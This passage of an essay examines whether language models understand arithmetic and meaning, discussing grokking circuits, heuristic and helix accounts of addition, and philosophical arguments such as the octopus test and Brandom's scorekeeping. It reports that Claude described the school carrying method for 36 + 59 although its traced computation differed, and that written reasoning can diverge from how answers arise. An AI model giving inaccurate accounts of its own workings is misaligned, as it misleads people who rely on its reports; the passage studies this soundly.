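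When the team analyzed the weights, they found that the network was adding angles. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle. To add 71 to 55, start at 55 and go 71 steps further round, which leads to 13. Starting again at 0 takes no extra work, because the circle is already closed. The network stores each number's place on the circle as a cosine and a sine, and combines two places using these identities:

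cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus and k is a whole number called the *frequency*. At frequency k, the numbers go round the circle k times. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer gets the highest score because its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1.

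Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1. The cosines for 5 and 4 are −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine for 2, which is the right answer, since 9 is 2 more than 7. The scores are:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

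With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer's neighbors would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbors about −2.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines, its accuracy didn't change. Deleting everything from its final scores except the parts that the algorithm uses reduced its already tiny loss by 70%. When they instead deleted the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of the sum, the network did worse than random guessing. The replacement test is stronger evidence than clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which made Claude behave strangely, because it shows that the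 team's explanation can substitute for most of the network.

Because the team knew the algorithm, they could also measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorized. The circular method then developed until about pass 9,400, while the network's score on unfamiliar sums stayed low. After that, the network lost its memorized answers, and its score on unfamiliar sums jumped. The team attribute this to *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, because the circular method needs smaller weights than the memorized table. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never grokked.

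So the sudden jump is a poor guide to when the network learned to add. On an ability-based account, the network began to understand modular addition around pass 10,000. Dr Decode could say that it began thousands of passes earlier, while the memorized answers still hid its learning.

Other networks learn the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) discusses studies in which changing the training settings produced a different circuit, and proposes a single abstract algorithm behind the different circuits.

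Researchers can also miss a mechanism by looking for it in the wrong form. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime number turn multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so 5 × 4 is 3⁹. Since 3⁶ is 1, this equals 3³, which is 6. When the numbers are arranged by their exponents, only a few frequencies matter, and the method is again a clock. Without that rearrangement, the networks seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a much messier method.

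### What the small network grasps

The network can add, but no direction in it stands for addition. Claude 3 Sonnet did have a feature for functions that add, and amplifying it made the model treat a multiplication as an addition. But a system can detect addition without being able to add, so searching for detectors may be the wrong way to find out whether a network grasps a concept like this one.

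The network does better on inference, but only within narrow limits. It reliably gets from 5 and 4 to their sum, but it can't subtract, compare two numbers or count. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accurately describes the algorithm as representing numbers as rotations and combining them, but there is more to numbers than that. If we double every number in the addition table modulo 113, the table is still correct. For example, 5 + 4 = 9 becomes 10 + 8 = 18. So the table doesn't determine which symbol stands for one. Unlike a child who can count apples, the network has no way to identify which number is one. On Brandom's view, it has at most a small part of the concept of a number.

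The network's counterfactual sensitivity is just as uneven. If b were one larger, the answer would move one step round the circle, and the network gets this right for practically every pair. But it would be useless for a clock with 112 hours, because its angles are all multiples of 1/113 of a turn. A person who understands clocks could adapt at once. Beckmann and Queloz call the network's understanding *crystallized*. Training has fixed a principle in the network, but the network can't work out a new one for a new problem.

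The network is most impressive at recombination. It stores one representation for each of the 113 numbers and uses it whether the number comes first or second. By combining these representations, it can add thousands of pairs it never saw in training. This comes about as close as anything does to satisfying Evans's generality constraint, at least for thoughts of the form "a plus b".

Beckmann and Queloz hold that the network has reached their highest tier, principled understanding. Its method relies on facts about geometry, replaces thousands of separate addition facts with one compact circuit, and works for new cases. One worry is that a pocket calculator also has a compact circuit that adds correctly, and few people would say that it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its method from examples, while an engineer gave the calculator its method.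 But then understanding depends partly on a system's history, and studying the finished circuit could not establish that the system understands addition.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

A general language model learns addition along with everything else in its training text, and it doesn't have to learn a single neat method. Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku answering 36 + 59 shows one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. In Beckmann and Queloz's summary, which draws on *Circuit Tracing*, the estimate is about 92, the last digit is 5, and a further path gives the last two digits as 95.

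An estimate and a last digit can be enough for an exact answer. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so it doesn't matter that the estimate is off by 3. But if the estimate were 89, the closest such number would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten. The model raises and lowers the scores of many possible answers instead of picking the closest number, but the idea is the same. The method taught in school doesn't need an estimate, because carrying the one determines the tens digit.

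When asked how it got 95, however, the model described the school method. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and added the tens. This is a good explanation of why the answer is 95, but the graph shows a different computation. The mismatch is probably because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add by getting better at predicting answers. Training didn't require the model's explanation to match the way it adds.

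People make similar mistakes about themselves. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons, but that doesn't show that they didn't understand stockings.

The false report is therefore strong evidence against trusting a model's account of its own workings, but much weaker evidence about whether the model grasps addition. On Brandom's view, the report may even count in the model's favor, because the model can give a valid reason for its answer, regardless of how it produced the answer. If the model writes out each step before answering, it can follow the school method in those steps, and its description may then be true.

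### Heuristics or trigonometry

We can't learn how language models add in general from a single sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four open models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) short problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama3-8B, they identified a circuit that accounts for 96% of the model's performance on problems it gets right. They also found that in the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer are enough to produce most of those layers' contribution.

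Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, or to results with a certain remainder. No single neuron picks out 158, but their combined effects can make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics* and consider it neither memorization nor a proper algorithm.

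The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic. This figure is less precise than it sounds, because a neuron only had to match about 60% of a pattern, and the researchers chose the patterns by looking at the neurons. Their removal experiments are more convincing. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems where that heuristic applies from about 95% to 66% on average, and had less effect on other problems. The remaining heuristics presumably made up for much of the loss.

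They also looked for something like grokking in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, but didn't find it. In the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, the heuristics already accounted for most of the model's success, and they grew gradually after that.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, all three represent a number by its place on several circles at once, together with its size:

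helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C turns these nine values into a full activation vector. The numbers 6, 36 and 96 fall at the same point on the circle with T = 10 because they end in the same digit, and all even numbers fall at the same point on the circle with T = 2. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, or helix, which gives the representation its name.

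To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with one number wrong and replaced its activations for that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 3.1 for a curve with the same number of terms but no circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. Later in the network, the activations fit a helix for a + b. Layers 14 to 18 seem to build this helix from those for a and b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

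This looks like the small network's clock, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect that the models use the trigonometric identities, and say that the clock may be only one of several methods, particularly in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less influence.

### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Both studies used GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't explain their disagreement. Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same mechanism at different levels. For example, a neuron that reads the circle with T = 10 and becomes active only near one point on it might respond to sums that end in 4, 5 or 6. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic about the last digit, Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that the neuron reads part of a helix, and both would be correct.

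They disagree, though, about whether the whole mechanism is an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues think that circles are only part of a more complicated mechanism. The helix for a + b is evidence against the strictest version of their view, because neurons that each directly promoted an answer wouldn't first need to build a representation of the sum. But GPT-J gets about one in five of these sums wrong, and when Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of its most important neurons with their formula, the result was only about 75% as good as with the real inputs. Most plausibly, these models combine a rough version of the clock with other partial methods, and the mixture differs from model to model.

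Finding circles isn't enough to show that a model uses a clock to add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models can have similar representations of numbers and still differ fundamentally in how those representations function. In models that learn addition from scratch, whether circles appear can depend on how the models split numbers into tokens. Both earlier studies used models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token, so a model that processes one digit at a time may well add differently.

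Some evidence suggests that language models reuse the same mechanism for addition across different tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama answers questions about things that come in cycles, such as months. It found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as in ordinary addition, rather than a circle with 12 places for months. Changing the activations picked out by probes trained only on addition problems also changed the answers to the questions about cycles in the expected way. *Assign and Add* (2026) found that a small transformer uses the same circuit to add plain numbers and to add symbols whose values it must first look up.

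These models apply the same mechanism to a question that doesn't look like arithmetic. This is better evidence that they have a concept of addition than a high score on sums would be, since a high score could come from a trick that works only after a plus sign.

### Whether one method is required

Beckmann and Queloz think that language models usually work like this, with many mechanisms running side by side. They call these *parallel mechanisms* and, in a later version of their paper, a "motley mix". Cruder mechanisms can outweigh one that captures a real principle. They cite studies of logical arguments in which a model had a circuit that processes logical form correctly. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument if it had absurd premises, such as "all vegetations are institutions", because other mechanisms responded to the content. People have the same weakness, which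 psychologists call belief bias.

Understanding seems to involve seeing how a few principles explain many cases, which is one reason to require a single method. Beckmann and Queloz first suggested that people may value having few principles mainly because they can't keep a thousand rules in mind, so a model without that limit might understand by using many more rules. The later version puts more weight on trust. Even if a model does well on a wide range of problems, its answers don't show whether it relies on a principle or on many shallow rules that may fail on the next problem.

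That is a good reason for caution, but several partial methods could still amount to understanding. The small network adds up the results of five circles, any one of which would leave several answers almost tied. Claude's two main paths would also always give the right answer together if the estimate was never off by 5 or more. The important question is whether the parts together cover every case. The five circles do, but whatever GPT-J uses for two-digit sums clearly doesn't.

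People would fail the stricter standard. The psychologist Robert Siegler found that the same child will count on her fingers for one sum, remember the answer to another, and break a third into easier parts. Adults adding 36 and 59 might carry the one, or add 60 and subtract 1. Even the school method combines a rule with memorized facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15.

Using one method consistently doesn't guarantee understanding either. Some children always subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, even when the smaller digit is on top, and so conclude that 52 − 38 is 26. Their method is simpler and more uniform than the correct one, but they have misunderstood subtraction.

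Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their shortcuts and look for a principle that unifies them, while the mechanisms in a language model seem to work without much central control. This is a fairer standard, though many adults who can carry the one have never wondered why it works. It concerns what someone does when two methods disagree. A person who adds 36 and 59, forgets to carry and gets 85 may notice that 36 + 60 is 96 and go back to find the mistake. A language model that writes out its steps and catches the same slip has done something similar. The network that adds almost perfectly modulo 113 can't do this because it has no second method for checking the first.

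## Which versions of the statistical-pattern charge features answer

Someone can accept that a network adds by trigonometry and still say that language models only reproduce statistical patterns, because people use that phrase for at least five different claims:

1. Models retrieve stored text.
2. They use only information about which words occur together.
3. They rely on shallow shortcuts.
4. They learn the form of language but not what it refers to.
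5. They undertake no commitments and answer to no norms.

A critic can make one version of the charge without the others. For example, a system could use no shortcuts and still fail to refer to anything.

### Retrieving stored text

Block's machine looks up the conversation so far in a database of all possible exchanges and gives the reply stored next to it. Millière and Buckner explain that Block meant it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. His machine would pass, although whoever filled in the database did all the thinking.

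No real machine could work like this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these messages are gibberish, but a database of only the sensible ones would still be impossibly large for conversations of a few pages.

A more modest claim is that models store their training text and return whatever fits the question. This would also take too much space. A model with 8 billion weights that can store 4 bits in each has room for 4 gigabytes. Ten trillion tokens of training text take up roughly 40,000 gigabytes, so the model could hold about one ten-thousandth of it. Compression would help, but not nearly enough. Millière and Buckner also cite research showing that models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

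Interventions are better evidence than new text, because a machine could still produce new text by splicing together old fragments. When researchers replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered a question about Dallas with "Sacramento", an answer that no stored passage about Dallas would supply.

The retrieval claim is therefore false as a general account of language models, but it is true of some passages, which models can reproduce word for word. Prashanth and colleagues (2025) distinguish several reasons for this. A model may recite a passage because it occurred many times in training, or reconstruct one that follows an obvious pattern, such as a list of consecutive numbers. It may also recollect one that was neither common nor predictable. Reconstruction needs no stored copy, so an exact match with the training text doesn't always show that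 the model retrieved it.

Recitation isn't evidence of a lack of understanding either. An actor who has memorized a speech from *Hamlet* may understand it very well, but we would have to ask about something other than its words to find out. Goldstein and Levinstein add that memorizing is compatible with representing if a representation only has to carry information. Memorizing casts doubt on representation only under stricter accounts, which require something like a model of the world or the ability to reason about it.

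Nobody could build Block's machine, but the example still matters for the dispute between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode. If understanding is just the ability to respond well, a machine with the full database would understand everything people can talk about. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to care about how a system produces its answers.

### Words that occur together

In 1957, Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not. He argued that a statistical model would treat them alike, since they were equally remote from anything people had said. Titus (2024) argues that sensitivity to statistical properties explains the behavior of language models better than sensitivity to meaning does.

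Co-occurrence, taken literally, is how often words appear near one another. It doesn't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". It would also be a poor guide to the next word after "The keys to the cabinet", because the nearest noun is singular. Language models mostly get such cases right, giving "are" a higher probability than "is". In one study, researchers trained models only on text in which every subject stood next to its verb, and the models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words came between the two. When researchers in another study erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model made more agreement errors.

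The co-occurrence claim fits early word-vector models much better, since they gave each word a single vector based on the words that usually appear near it. But as Arai and Tsugawa point out, a transformer gives "bank" different vectors in texts about rivers and texts about finance.

A model that has learned a fact in the form "A is B" may be unable to answer when asked about B. For example, it may be able to name a film star's mother but not the mother's famous son. This well-known failure, called the *reversal curse*, suggests that the model stores some facts in the order in which the text presents them. A model that knew only about co-occurrence should do equally well on both questions, because two names that occur together do so in both directions. The failure is still evidence against grasp, because anybody who understands "is the mother of" can turn the fact around.

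The co-occurrence claim is right about some completions. A model needs only a learned association to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A critic could extend the claim to any regularity in text, however abstract, but then rules of grammar and positions in Othello would count too. This broader claim is hard to refute, but it no longer identifies anything that models lack.

### Shallow shortcuts

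Many critics accept that models produce new text and follow grammar, but think they succeed only on problems similar to those in their training data. Statisticians call this *interpolation*, as opposed to *extrapolation*, which means answering correctly where there was little or no training data.

There is good evidence that models use shortcuts. Millière and Buckner report that models which solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Goldstein and Levinstein cite findings that GPT-4o and similar models couldn't solve simple variants of the Cheryl's birthday puzzle, in which one person knows only the month, another knows only the day, and each works out the date partly from what the other doesn't know.

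Even the Othello model, whose internal board passed demanding tests, may use thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. A system with a good representation may not use it in a principled way.

A model's written reasoning can also be misleading, because the steps it writes down may not be the ones that lead to its answer. In some experiments, models trained on invalid or nonsensical reasoning steps sometimes gave more correct answers than models trained on valid ones. Researchers have to look inside the model or alter the steps to find out whether the answer depends on them.

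Millière and Buckner challenge the claim that there are only shortcuts with the example of a transformer trained on short programs. A program might set x to 5, then y to x, then z to y, and the network has to give the value of z. Early in training, the network relied on shallow tricks, but it later developed a mechanism that follows the chain of assignments step by step, whatever the variables and values are. The philosopher Nicholas Shea would call this *non-content-specific* computation, because the same procedure works regardless of what the inputs are about, whereas the association between curiosity and the cat works only for that phrase.

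The program network is small and specialized, so it shows what transformers can learn rather than what any commercial model has learned. But circuits for addition and for valid arguments suggest that language models also learn some general procedures, alongside cruder ones that can override them. The shortcut claim is therefore true of some models on some tasks, but not of everything they do. Reported failures also become outdated quickly, since newer models often solve problems that GPT-4o could not.

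Whether all these successes are also interpolation depends on what makes a new problem similar to the old ones. If similarity means something like shared wording, the program network does more than interpolate. A defender of the charge could instead count two problems as similar whenever the same reasoning solves both, but then anyone who reasons well is interpolating, and calling it interpolation is no longer a criticism.

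### What a system can learn from statistics

A critic might reply that the general procedures are themselves statistical, since the models learned them by predicting text. The argument would be:

1. Language models learn by fitting the statistics of their training text.
2. Whatever a system learns in this way is itself only a statistic.
3. So language models have only statistics, and no understanding.

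The second premise is false. The modular addition network was trained only to predict answers, yet it learned to combine angles. Each sum appeared equally often in its data, so learning how often sums appeared would not have helped it.

Millière and Buckner call inferences like this the *redescription fallacy*. Developers train models to predict tokens, but it doesn't follow that predicting tokens is all the models do. Similarly, natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but people do more than reproduce. Most models also get further training with other goals.

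In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly explains the mistake using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: what problem a system solves, what representations and procedures it uses, and how its hardware carries them out. "Pattern matching" is a fair answer to the first question but leaves the second almost entirely unanswered. Kelly compares it to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved one valley rather than another.

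The inference would also wrongly imply that people lack understanding. In 1996, Jenny Saffran and colleagues played infants a stream of made-up syllables without pauses, and the infants could pick out the "words" using only how often one syllable followed another. Nobody thinks that children who begin this way can never understand words. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that human cognition involves a lot of statistical learning.

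None of this shows that language models understand anything. A system trained on statistics can learn only a statistical pattern, as the same addition network did when it first memorized its training sums, so researchers have to find out what each system has learned.

Kelly also objects that when a model compresses its training text, it keeps the patterns but loses the links between particular claims and the evidence for them. It can therefore cite an article that doesn't exist, with a plausible author, journal and page number. Kelly concludes that better prediction alone can't turn a model's output into evidence. This seems right, but it is more a problem for trusting models than for their understanding, since most people know that Paris is the capital of France without any idea where they learned it.

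### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, don't need the faulty second premise. They argue that a system trained only on form, such as written marks, has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. Each pair (e, i) in M links an expression to something a speaker can use it to convey, usually something about the world outside language. Text contains only the expressions.

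They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how well it works. The octopus can send a reply like "Great idea!", because B used to say such things, but it can't build the catapult and doesn't know what coconuts are. When a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful reply.

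The story supports two claims. The first is a prediction that a system like the octopus will fail when it has to deal with something new. This prediction hasn't held up well for language models, which now give sensible advice about bears and catapults. But their training text is full of both, while the octopus had only small talk to learn from. The second claim is that the octopus means nothing by its messages even when they work, so good advice can't refute it.

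Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021, in a paper mostly about the dangers of ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in their training text. They use the phrase for systems that join pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. In their view, readers find the result coherent because they are used to interpreting one another and supply the meaning themselves. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna still take this view and describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text.

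A list of well-labeled features doesn't answer Bender and Koller, because their argument doesn't depend on what is inside a trained model. They could say that a feature for coconuts only tracks the word "coconut" and the words that appear with it. An answer has to explain how a system could learn to represent coconuts from text.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as physicists do about particles they can't see. They leave open whether it would then represent the catapult. They also point out that the argument applies only to systems trained purely on text, and many current models also process images.

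### Three routes from text to the world

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that reference matters less to meaning than Bender and Koller assume. "Perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machine exists. Its meaning seems to come from its connections with concepts such as energy, friction and work. The view that meaning comes from such connections is called conceptual role semantics. Text provides plenty of evidence about these connections.

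However, as Millière and Buckner note, Block's version of this theory also required a concept to mediate between a thinker's perceptions and actions, and a text-only model neither perceives nor acts in any straightforward way. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use the word "and" to raise another problem. "A and B" is true only when A and B are both true, and an electrical circuit that turns on a lamp only when two switches are on has the same structure, but the circuit doesn't mean "and". They conclude that a system expresses conjunction only if the things it joins already have meanings.

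A fuller conceptual role would exclude the lamp, because nobody can use two switches to argue about energy or friction. But a larger structure can still fit more than one thing. For example, the addition table modulo 113 stays correct when we double every number in it. So conceptual role may be a large part of meaning without being enough to connect a concept with the world.

The second route is structural correspondence, which Williams discusses partly as a reply to the octopus argument. That argument is strongest if a state can represent something only through a causal link to it, but maps represent places partly by matching their layout. Some cells in a rat's brain are each active in a particular place, and the connections between these cells match which places are next to each other. According to several theories of navigation, a rat can use this network to find a short path before setting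 off.

The octopus might do something similar. Suppose the islanders often mention that the spring is ten minutes' walk from the beach and the hill is five minutes beyond the spring. To predict such messages, the octopus could arrange its internal states for the three places in a line, then work out that the hill is fifteen minutes from the beach, even if nobody had said so. This would be hard to explain as just a habit of putting words together. But as with color words, a critic can still ask whether the octopus's success depends on the layout of the island or only on how people write about it.

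The third route is learning history. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback gives a model's internal states the function of tracking facts. On their view, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. A text-only model could represent coconuts if it had the right kind of feedback. A model that only learned which pixels usually appear next to each other might represent nothing beyond images.

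One difficulty is that human raters reward what they believe, so if most of them think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training favors saying so. But people learn many facts from teachers who are sometimes wrong, and they can still think about the Moon. Feedback also needn't come from raters' opinions. For example, developers can train a model to write programs and reward it only if the programs work.

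Features can show that a model has a state for coconuts and that this state helps produce accurate answers, but whether the state represents coconuts depends on the theory of representation.

### Whether words need intentions

Hattangadi and Schoubye's main argument is that language models' outputs are meaningless because the models lack the right kind of intentions. They hold that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions.

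In the central example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks the object is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would probably agree that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners found another interpretation more natural.

Some philosophers think that words can refer without any such help from the speaker. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when she reads on a bad website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Lucy's only belief about Peano is false, yet she has said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. The name refers to Peano because of its history in the community Lucy learned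 it from. Language models also learn names from that community, so the names they use may refer in the same way.

Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. Saul Kripke, who developed this theory of names, imposed the same condition. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Other philosophers have tried to replace or drop the condition. One suggestion is that a model doesn't need the intention because its design already ensures that it uses names as they are used in its training text.

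The intentions that Hattangadi and Schoubye require are connections between a speaker's internal representations and what she says. The speaker needn't be able to report these intentions. Sita means the animal when she says "bat" because her concept of the animal leads her to say it. The second half of their argument is therefore partly a claim about mechanism, which researchers can test.

Their evidence about the mechanism is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true of the vector that enters the network, but later layers change it to fit the context. They also say that a model asked for directions uses only information about sequences of tokens, not about the places. The Dallas experiment suggests otherwise, since an internal state for Texas helped produce the name of the capital. Researchers could ask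 a model which mammals can fly, let it answer "bats", and then replace the animal sense with the sporting one in its activations. If it then described willow handles instead of wings, the animal sense had been guiding what it said.

Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that such a state is still only a vector, which one could interpret in infinitely many ways. But one could say the same of the activity in Sita's brain. If her brain states have a definite content because of how they developed and what they do, the same might be true of a model's states. Whether it is true is a question for the theories of representation.

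To argue that models aren't sensitive to meaning, they also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistics as ours. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. This is correct, but holding the statistics fixed removes the only way meaning could affect the model. If people used "snow" to mean rain and otherwise spoke as we do, they would write about snow falling on hot days, and a model would learn different patterns from their texts. The same reasoning would show that a thermometer isn't sensitive to temperature, because we can suppose that the temperature changes while the mercury stays where it is.

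Even if the outputs are meaningless, the model could still understand something. Goldstein and Levinstein mention somebody who reads French sentences aloud without knowing any French. Whether his sentences mean anything is debatable, but he obviously has a mind. Conversely, a photocopy of a book is meaningful although the photocopier understands nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that people can learn a lot by treating a model's outputs as if they had a meaning.

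### Commitments and norms

Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. If your colleague tells you the bridge will be closed on Sunday, she commits herself to that claim and to whatever follows from it. If you ask how she knows, you challenge her to show that she is *entitled* to the claim. If she then says she'll drive across the bridge on Sunday, you can point out that her commitments conflict. Brandom calls keeping track of one another's commitments and entitlements *scorekeeping*.

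*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) argues that a language model's outputs enter this game but that the model doesn't play it. People decide whether an output is correct and whether to rely on it, and they bear the responsibility. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay.

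Arai and Tsugawa apply Brandom's theory to models more generously. Brandom thinks norms exist partly because people sanction one another for mistakes, and Arai and Tsugawa regard bad ratings from human reviewers as such sanctions. On their view, models and people together settle which sentences the models ought to produce.

Bad ratings change what a model tends to say, but Brandom distinguishes what someone tends to do from what she ought to do. Scolding a dog for sleeping on the sofa may keep it off the sofa, but it doesn't mean the dog has broken a promise. Unlike dogs, chatbots can defend a claim, withdraw it and point out contradictions in what a user has said, which looks a lot like scorekeeping. Fenoglio answers that a commitment depends on a participant's position in a practice, where others can hold it to account and it bears the consequences, and concludes that no behavior can satisfy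 this condition.

Internal evidence can't establish that a system is answerable for what it says. Examining a banknote under a microscope can show what it is made of but not that it is legal tender, because that depends on what people and institutions do with it. Fenoglio discusses experiments in which Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's activations and checked whether the model could report them. It sometimes could, but very unreliably. Fenoglio accepts the results but says they concern only causes. Reporting its own states accurately doesn't make a system answerable for its reports. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could make an artificial system answerable.

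This is convincing as a claim about responsibility. But it counts against understanding only if understanding requires a position of this kind, which is doubtful. Laws in the American South once barred enslaved people from testifying against white people, but enslaved people didn't understand any less because of those laws.

A follower of Brandom could reply that enslaved people held one another to account, and that the courts were wrong to exclude them. But the most obvious reason the courts were wrong is that enslaved people could give and assess reasons as well as anyone else. If such abilities entitle someone to a place in the game, then evidence about them matters again, including evidence from inside a model. For example, researchers could look for a state that marks a claim as one the model has made, and test whether changing that state affects what the model later defends or takes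 back.
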